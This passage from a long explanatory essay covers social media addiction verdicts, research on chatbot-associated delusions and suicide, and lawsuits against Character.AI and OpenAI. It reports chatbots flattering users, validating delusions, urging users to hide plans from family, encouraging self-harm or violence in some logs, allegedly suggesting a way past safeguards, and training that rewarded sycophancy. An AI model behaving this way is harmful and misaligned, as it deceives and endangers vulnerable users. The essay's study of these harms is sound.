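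The next individual case in Los Angeles was that of a Florida teenager known as R.K.C. Google, TikTok and Snap settled with him, but Meta refused. In July, days before jury selection, he dropped his claims against Meta, which said it had paid him nothing, according to the Daily Journal. His withdrawal suggests that a company willing to go to trial can still get a plaintiff to drop his claims, although R.K.C. already had money from the other three.

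Kuhl combined the next two cases into one trial. S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, said they had started on YouTube as young as 3 and on the other platforms at about 9. TikTok and YouTube settled with both of them. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before jury selection began on 28 October, and with K.D.B. two days after it began, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap was the only defendant left, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was due to testify. The company settled on 2 November, according to *Snap settles social media addiction lawsuit to avoid trial* (Bell, 2026).

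K.G.M.'s personal-injury case is therefore still the only one in which a jury has decided whether social media design harmed a user. Bellwether trials are supposed to give both sides a sample of outcomes, but so far there is only one verdict, reached by ten votes to two. The settlements are weak evidence about whether the products caused harm, since a company may settle to avoid publicity, an executive's testimony or the risk of another large award. More trials are due in 2027.

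### Free speech, Section 230 and proof

Critics of the verdict think the distinction between design and content is false. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction*, called it "illusory", because a platform consists of other people's posts and its design consists of editorial decisions about how to present them. Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) that if every video on Instagram showed paint drying, the same endless scroll and autoplay would addict nobody. He concluded that the harm comes from content, and that if plaintiffs can call every choice about presentation a design choice, Section 230 will protect almost nothing.

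The thought experiment shows that the features need appealing content to do harm, but they may still contribute to that harm. The rigid steering shaft in Erling Larsen's Corvair was harmless until another car hit his, yet General Motors could be held liable for the injuries the shaft added. A better test would keep the posts the same and change only the scrolling or the notifications. Social media companies can run such tests on millions of users, but they have published few of them, so outsiders cannot say how much of the harm each feature causes.

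The critics' argument is stronger for recommendation algorithms, because choosing which post a person sees next is much like what a newspaper editor does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them. The majority did not decide whether this protection covers an algorithm that responds only to how users behave, without regard to any message. A block on overnight use or a better age check raises fewer First Amendment problems, because it applies to every post alike.

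Goldman also doubts that causation was proved. He wrote that K.G.M.'s life was "full of trauma", that social media had perhaps helped her cope with it, and that most other plaintiffs probably have similar histories. A history of trauma makes it harder to judge whether a product harmed a particular person, though it does not by itself defeat a claim. Jurors had to imagine how K.G.M. would have fared with the same family but a less absorbing Instagram, which no study can establish for one person.

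He adds that any redesign will affect people who benefit from social media and were not represented at the trial. Justice Scalia made a similar argument about heart catheters in *Riegel*. The argument is weaker for Instagram because the FDA had reviewed the catheter, while no regulator reviewed infinite scroll before Meta offered it to children.

Some free-speech advocates worry most about small websites. If Section 230 is only a defence to liability, a website may have to pay for years of litigation before a judge decides that the law protects it. Deleting lawful posts whenever someone threatens to sue may be cheaper. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, replies that courts long treated Section 230 as a "blank check" for the industry's recklessness and have begun to correct the mistake. Meta has appealed in the K.G.M. case, and a California appeals court may now decide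 how far that correction goes.

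## Chatbots and mental-health crises: what is known about cause, 2023 to 2026

### A label for the user's illness

In 2025 journalists began to report on people who had talked to a chatbot for weeks and come to believe that they had made a historic discovery, woken a conscious machine or joined a secret mission. The press called this "AI psychosis". Psychosis means losing touch with reality, mainly through hallucinations or delusions, which are fixed false beliefs. "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, as the 2026 review *The Parallel Consultation* points out. Doctors treating these patients diagnose a recognised illness, such as a manic episode.

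The label favours the explanation that the user's own disorder is to blame, because it names that disorder and leaves out what the chatbot wrote. It also suggests a cause that researchers have not established. Clinicians have proposed more careful terms. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) use "AI-associated delusions" in *Delusions by design?*, and Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) use "AI-associated psychosis" in *You're Not Crazy*.

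Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who worked on the second paper, told López González that doctors do not know how the illness and the chatbot use are connected (*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*). Heavy use may be a symptom, like the many showers one of Sarma's patients takes when becoming manic. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may hasten or worsen an illness in someone who would have fallen ill anyway.

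Psychiatrists also disagree about prevention. Pierre and colleagues suggested that users who regard a chatbot as godlike may be at greater risk, and that better "AI literacy" might protect them. Jutla (2026), in *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility*, objected that such advice shifts responsibility from companies to users, just as the gambling industry shifted it to problem gamblers. Companies advertise chatbots as superhuman experts, Jutla argued, so a user who believes this has not misunderstood anything. The patient in the case report had worked with language models and knew how they functioned, yet she became deluded. She is only one patient, but her case is a reason to doubt that education alone would be enough.

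### Østergaard's hypothesis

In an August 2023 editorial, before anyone had confirmed a case, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. A user knows that the chatbot is a machine but feels as if a person is replying. According to Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard thought that this conflict could feed a delusion, especially if the chatbot also confirmed far-fetched ideas. His examples were hypothetical, such as a user who thinks that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot.

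Over the next two years, users, relatives and journalists wrote to Østergaard about similar episodes. His second editorial, in August 2025, put more weight on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Another editorial, *Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), extended the hypothesis to mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He suggested that a chatbot can lift the user's mood further, keep pace with racing thoughts, encourage sexual impulsiveness and keep the user awake all night.

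To test this, he opened a ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT praised him, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress and drafted a pitch for a cryptocurrency linked to the planets. He acknowledged that this was only one conversation and that he might have steered its replies. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions, but called his own opinion "quite uninteresting" until researchers had tested it.

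### How approval teaches agreement

The proposed mechanism begins with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People often like to hear that they are right, so whether training favors agreeing with them depends on how much their approval counts toward the score. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

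| | Candid reply | Agreeable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User approval | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if approval counts for 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Combined score if approval counts for 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With the higher weight, training favours the worse answer, although nobody set out to build a flatterer.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, finishing the rollout on 25 April. Users found that the updated model flattered them, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy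 in check.

OpenAI's checks before the launch had looked good. A small group of users who tried the new model liked it, but users would be expected to like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the model. It later called the decision "the wrong call" and said it would make such behaviour a reason to block a launch.

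This is unusually direct evidence for a system-fault explanation, because OpenAI itself traced a change in the product's behaviour to its own training and testing. However, it does not show whether that behaviour contributed to illness. The update was also available for only a few days, so it cannot account for delusions that developed over weeks or months. If sycophancy contributed to those delusions, versions that OpenAI did not withdraw must have been sycophantic too.

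### From agreement to conviction

A language model writes each reply from the text so far, so its earlier agreement with a user becomes part of the input for the next one. ChatGPT's memory feature can also carry details from one conversation to another. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Østergaard described how a chatbot could reinforce a vulnerable user's unusual ideas. The user mentions a slightly unusual idea and the chatbot supports it, which encourages the user to offer a stranger version, and the chatbot supports that too. Dolan reports that Østergaard linked this to theories that people with psychosis give too much weight to evidence that confirms their beliefs.

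Repeated agreement from a chatbot could quickly make a user confident in an odd idea. Suppose the user starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the idea is true, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds, and after five the user is 78% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should still be only 10% sure.

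Friends and relatives might interrupt this process by disagreeing. Pierre and colleagues suggest that some users come to prefer the chatbot because of that disagreement, and so lose touch with the people most likely to challenge them. Talking to a chatbot late into the night also reduces sleep, and lack of sleep is a risk factor for psychosis and mania. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) combines both explanations in a provisional mechanism, in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. Each step is plausible, but researchers have better evidence for the chatbot's part in the process than for what happens in the user's mind.

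### Patients in case reports

Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old medical professional in California with no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. ChatGPT wrote that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Later it wrote, "You're not crazy." Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with her brother.

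She recovered with antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the medication and she had again lost sleep, the delusions returned. By then ChatGPT ran on a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her second episode developed largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues see this as supporting the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they concluded from the logs before her first admission that ChatGPT had helped to form her first delusions, and had not just been their subject, as a television might be.

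A case that Danish psychiatrists published in August 2026 has fewer alternative explanations. A student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness and no drug use, uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he became convinced that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT supported these beliefs and urged him to hide them from people who would not understand. His family took him to hospital after he contacted several politicians. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

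He is certain that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree, though they acknowledge they cannot know what would have happened without it. He had been under severe strain, with a thesis to finish, both parents newly ill and another relative dying. A clean psychiatric record is also limited evidence that a chatbot caused the illness, since everyone who develops a psychotic illness has a first episode.

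Other reports describe patients with more obvious reasons to be ill. They include *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026), and *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026).

| Patient | Involvement of the chatbot | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
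| Man in his thirties (Shah and Morrin) | Praised his "spiritual awakening", played down mania and discouraged his prescribed medication | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then about five hours' sleep in six nights |
| Man aged 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | He spent most evenings alone with it during treatment | Doctors had already diagnosed psychosis |
| Girl aged 13 (Aquilina) | Suggested that she had supernatural powers | Fever, confusion and a week without sleep |

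Shah and Morrin thought drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's illness. The chatbot may still have harmed him by delaying his recovery, since he cited its advice when he refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department.

Case reports can document what a chatbot wrote and when, but not how often such cases occur, because doctors publish striking cases and nobody writes up the user who discussed a strange idea with ChatGPT and came to no harm.

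### Hospital records and a survey

Researchers in Denmark looked for cases more systematically by searching about 10.7 million clinical notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025 on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The words appeared in notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to understand their symptoms.

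Neither number is a rate, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Østergaard, who led the study, called the harmful cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. The Danish student's case supports him. The student mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at hospital, but nobody pursued it, and his psychiatrist read the log only months later. But a note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT does not establish that the patient would have been well without it, and the researchers said they had not shown a direct causal link.

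Buck and Maheux surveyed young adults for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Those at higher risk of psychosis were more likely to use chatbots for emotional support and to describe them as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. They were also much more likely to report delusion-like experiences involving chatbots. The researchers questioned everyone only once, so the answers fit equally well with chatbots causing harm and with people turning to chatbots as they become unwell.

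### Nineteen users' chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the complete chat logs of 19 users, supplied by the users or their families. Many participants came from a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them. The researchers defined 28 categories of message and used another language model to label the logs.

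The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, but those with GPT-5 also contained sycophancy and delusions.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such talk may keep people engaged, although a user already attached to a chatbot would probably both flirt more and stay longer.

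The researchers checked messages about suicide and violence by hand. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and one chart. A passage in the results gives 17%, possibly by mistake, since that is close to the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

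In these logs, the chatbots often added to the users' delusions. But Moore and colleagues chose people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusion. If a chatbot flatters everyone at the same rate, flattery alone cannot explain why these 19 users became deluded and others did not. Comparing them with equally heavy users who stayed well would show whether the chatbots treated the two groups differently.

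### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on emotional use of chatbots, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen).

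On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and the season or holidays could have had the same effect. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence. At equal amounts of use, people who used either chatbot voice were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavier use. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than free conversation did.

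Fang and colleagues found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they scored at the start. But the study did not assign people to longer or shorter use, so the link may exist because participants who were having a bad month talked to ChatGPT more.

The trial also provides almost no evidence about psychosis, which it did not measure. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes, while Eugene Torres, a New York accountant whose delusions *The New York Times* reported, had spent up to 16 hours a day. Detecting an effect on psychosis would also have required far more people. If 1 person in 4,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, about 0.02 cases would be expected among 981 people in four weeks. A tenfold increase in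 risk would raise that to 0.2, so a trial of this size would most likely still have recorded none.

In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to examine more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average across all users can therefore hide what happens to the heaviest users, as it can with gambling machines.

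### Tests with simulated patients

Researchers cannot ethically try to make a person delusional, so many test chatbots with invented patients. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which the user becomes steadily more deluded. The themes include messianic missions and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Each theme has an explicit version and an implicit one, where the user only hints at the delusion. Chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees and did worse with the implicit versions, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. This matters because a person in the early stages of an illness may only hint at it.

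In a March 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Elaine Shen and colleagues evaluated chatbots' responses to psychotic prompts. PsyPost reported their result for the free version of ChatGPT under the headline *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. A ratio that large shows a marked weakness, but it doesn't show how often the chatbot fails, because a chatbot that almost never fails with ordinary prompts could have a high ratio and still answer most psychotic prompts well.

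Models also differ in how they respond to delusions. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with psychosis and found that Grok and Gemini tended to encourage the delusions, while newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude were more likely to calm the user (summarised in Brajeshwar, *Study Finds Some Chatbots Encourage Delusions in Simulated Psychosis Users*). If some chatbots can respond well to a deluded user, then in product-liability terms a safer design appears to be feasible.

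OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27% for the version released in August. The company chose conversations in which models were likely to fail. Clinicians who reviewed 677 responses found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. The size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI wrote the standards and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even so, the August version's low score matters because millions of people had been using it.

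Simulations measure what a chatbot writes but not how it affects the reader. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which built its simulated users from old Reddit posts, describes such conversations as stress tests rather than faithful copies of a patient's illness. Most simulated conversations are also short. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, published in April 2026, argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks, which a 12-turn script can hardly reproduce. *DelusionEval* (2026) calls for tests based on long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people.

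### What OpenAI's percentages count

In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated what percentage of its users show signs of a crisis. Raicu noted in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of people.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
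| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person may appear in all three rows, so they can't be added up to 2.96 million people. The figures come from automated tools, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that finding most of these rare events means accepting some false alarms. Moore and colleagues also had false alarms. They read the 133 messages that their software had labelled as violent thoughts and rejected 51 of them, or 38%. OpenAI's tools may be more or less accurate than that, and they may also miss people who express themselves indirectly.

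Even perfect counts would not establish the cause. If 1 user in 250 had an illness that can involve psychosis or mania, and one in six of them wrote something that revealed it in a given week, about 533,000 users would be counted even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. That is nearly all of the 560,000 in OpenAI's figure. The published percentage would be the same if ChatGPT had caused the illness in 5% of these users, which would be 28,000 people and a very serious harm, or if it had made all 560,000 users worse.

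To tell these possibilities apart, OpenAI would need to know how many similar people who don't use ChatGPT show the same signs, and which of its users were unwell before they started using it. The company does now know from its head counts that large numbers of people in crisis use its product, and that will matter to the lawsuits whatever caused the crises.

### Vulnerable users and helpful chatbots

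Psychiatrists who doubt that chatbots cause psychosis can point out that patients have built delusions around new machines for at least a century. A 1919 paper described people who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, and *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* describes patients who think that social media platforms read their thoughts. On this view, chatbots have changed the content of delusions but not the number of people who have them. Pierre and colleagues add that careful doctors might find sleep loss, drug use, recent trauma or an undiagnosed illness in many of the people whom newspapers describe as previously healthy.

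This argument is strong against the claim that chatbots often make healthy people psychotic, but weaker against the claim that they make vulnerable people worse. The imaginary machine of 1919 never answered, whereas ChatGPT told the Danish student that his ideas were groundbreaking. Many people have some vulnerability, such as a bereavement or several nights of poor sleep, without ever becoming ill. If a sycophantic chatbot triggers illness in some of them, the vulnerability and the product are both causes.

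Chatbots also help some people. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. Developers built that chatbot for treatment, so the result may not apply to ChatGPT, and a waiting list is a weak comparison. Østergaard has said that the trials so far do not impress him. Still, a general chatbot may comfort many lonely users and harm a few, and evidence of one effect would not disprove the other. A change that protects the few could reduce the benefit to the others.

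### The study that would separate the explanations

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare psychiatric patients' chat logs with their medical histories. This could show whether a patient's delusions appeared before or after the chatbot began to encourage them. Even if the delusions appeared afterward, the chatbot may not have caused them, because an illness can begin weeks before anyone notices. A study of patients alone also cannot show how many similar users stayed well.

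A randomised trial could better distinguish between the three possibilities that Sarma described, because each would produce different results. Researchers could recruit heavy users, leave half of them with the standard chatbot and give the other half a version that disagrees more readily and suggests breaks. Nobody would receive a riskier product than the one they already had. With the participants' consent, the researchers would follow their medical records for a year.

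| If chatbot use is | The group with the less agreeable chatbot should have |
|---|---|
| Only a symptom of illness | As many episodes, equally severe |
| Something that worsens or hastens illness | Later or milder episodes |
| A trigger for people who would have stayed well | Fewer people who ever fall ill |

A year might be too short to tell a prevented illness from a delayed one, so the researchers would have to keep following the participants' records. The trial would also have to be large. At a rate of 1 first episode per 4,000 people a year, 200,000 people given the less agreeable chatbot would have about 50 first episodes. If the standard chatbot doubled the risk, the same number of people using it would have about 100, which would be a clear difference. Recruiting ordinary users would not work, because if only 2% of them used the standard chatbot heavily enough to double their risk,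 the total would rise only from 50 to 51.

Few organisations could find 400,000 heavy users, but OpenAI has at times had 800 million people using ChatGPT every week. It already assigns some of them to different versions of a model before a launch. In April 2025 it used such a test to learn which version people liked. It described measuring ratings, preferences and patterns of use, but did not mention measuring health.

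## The chatbot lawsuits and the companies' defences, 2024 to 2026

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida filed the first American suit that blamed a chatbot company for a death. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. He had spent months on Character.AI, an app where people talk to artificial characters, and had grown attached to one based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked.

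Character Technologies asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the suit under the First Amendment. It relied on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words rather than any right of its own to speak them. In May 2025 Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage of the case that the chatbot's output was speech.

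Conway was more definite about product liability. She acknowledged that courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products, but she treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims concerned alleged defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

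Conway also held that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The failure-to-warn claim could continue because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. Google remained in the case, partly because Garcia alleged that its engineers had first built the underlying model, which could make Google liable as the maker of a component. In making these rulings, Conway assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

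Free-speech advocates attacked the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman said the court was plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticised the same passage, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* argued that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. The suits over Dungeons & Dragons and Doom support FIRE's point. But the company's argument was awkward, as Goldman acknowledged, because it invoked the dead boy's rights as a listener.

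Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. In January 2026 they settled with Garcia and in four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Her earlier ruling can still persuade other judges, but it does not bind them, and no appeals court reviewed it.

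### The Raine family's allegations

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), has seven counts, including strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and helped him plan his death, an account their lawyers set out in Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). When he wrote that he wanted someone in his family to notice and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep his plans hidden.

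The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. If true, this would be especially damaging, because OpenAI had already built a tool that detected the danger. The Raines also count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as by Adam, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because some may have come in messages that urged him to get help.

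*Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the parents' lawyers promised to prove OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market. They allege that in May 2024 the company compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week so that it could launch before a Google announcement. In October 2025 the family added an allegation of deliberate misconduct. They said OpenAI had once told its models to refuse to discuss suicide but later told them to keep the conversation going, and that in February 2025 it removed suicide from a list of prohibited topics. If a jury found malice, it could add punitive damages, as the K.G.M. jury did against Meta and YouTube.

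### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 filing, OpenAI gave the user-pathology explanation in detail. It blamed Adam's "misuse" and said he had broken its terms of use, which required anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested the pretext Adam used to get past its safeguards.

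The defence based on the terms of use looks weak. OpenAI did not verify users' ages at the time, and surveys had already found that many American teenagers used ChatGPT for schoolwork. A rule against discussing self-harm also suggests that the company expected some users to do it, which would make such misuse foreseeable.

OpenAI's second argument concerned Adam's history. It said he had told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that he had sought help from people around him and felt ignored, and that he had raised the dose of a medicine known to increase the risk of suicidal thoughts in young people. This history bears on cause, because it makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But it also means that ChatGPT had received repeated signs of that danger. OpenAI filed the full conversations under seal, so outsiders cannot judge which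 side has quoted them more fairly.

OpenAI also looked for evidence outside the logs. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, along with any photographs, videos and eulogies. Edelson called the request "intentional harassment". A defendant who wants to show that something else caused a death needs to learn about the rest of the person's life, but such a request can also discourage other families from suing.

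According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. These referrals support OpenAI's position on warnings, but they do not show that the design was safe, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and validate a suicide plan in the next. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could degrade in long exchanges. Edelson said the company had no explanation for Adam's last hours, when ChatGPT allegedly gave him a "pep talk" and offered to write a suicide note.

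OpenAI also cited a clause limiting its liability, in which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk. In Craig Smallwood's suit over Lineage II, a similar clause limited a claim of ordinary negligence but not one of gross negligence. Because Adam was a minor, his parents may also be able to cancel the agreement.

Finally, OpenAI invoked Section 230. That law covers information that someone else provided, but ChatGPT composes its own replies. Under the statute, anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider, and the two legislators who wrote the law have said it does not cover generative AI. OpenAI could respond that ChatGPT builds its replies from users' prompts and from text that other people wrote. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

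### The coordinated cases

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. One of the firms, the Lanier Law Firm, was also preparing the K.G.M. case. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy placed twelve suits in a coordinated proceeding by an order in San Francisco Superior Court (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move. The Raines opposed it, as did the bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her. Murphy paused every case until a judge was appointed to run the proceeding, so the Raines lost much of their ten-week lead over the other families.

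Five of the first eight cases concern people who died, aged 16 to 48. In the other three, plaintiffs aged 30 to 48 say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions. The plaintiffs in all eight cases blame GPT-4o for harm in or after April 2025, and their complaints focus on its memory, human-like manner and sycophancy. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew that month cannot explain all the cases, because Adam Raine died two weeks before its release. His parents therefore need to show that an earlier version was also dangerous.

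In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs' lawyers attributed "AI-related delusional disorder" to all these users, including Adam. Doctors do not recognise this diagnosis, but it may help plaintiffs get past the rule that a suicide breaks the causal chain. Sheila Watters could not get past that rule because she had no evidence that her son was ill. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT caused the users' illness, while OpenAI's lawyers look for signs that the users were ill before they used it.

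The proceeding has grown quickly. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge in July 2026 that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, is also a defendant in some of them. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. As of early December, the proceeding appears to have had no trial and no ruling on whether the complaints are legally valid, and no trial date seems to have been reported. No jury anywhere is known to have reached a verdict on whether a chatbot injured someone.

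### Lyons v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate is suing in the California proceeding, and Soelberg's estate, represented by Emily Lyons, filed a separate suit in federal court in December 2025.

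OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss Lyons's suit or suspend it until the state courts had dealt with Adams's. He refused in April 2026. Adams's case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to a killing, and Lyons's concerns whether it contributed to a suicide. Seeborg reasoned that OpenAI might have known of one risk and not the other, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He also wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law, which allows but does not require federal judges to defer to a state case. He did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

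The two suits will test the user-pathology explanation in different ways. OpenAI can argue against Lyons that Soelberg was already ill and responsible for his own acts. Adams had no part in the conversations, so OpenAI cannot accuse her of misusing ChatGPT. It can still ask a jury to assign some responsibility to her son. In California, that would reduce what OpenAI owes for harms such as the loss of love and companionship, but not for financial losses.

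### Plaintiffs who were already ill

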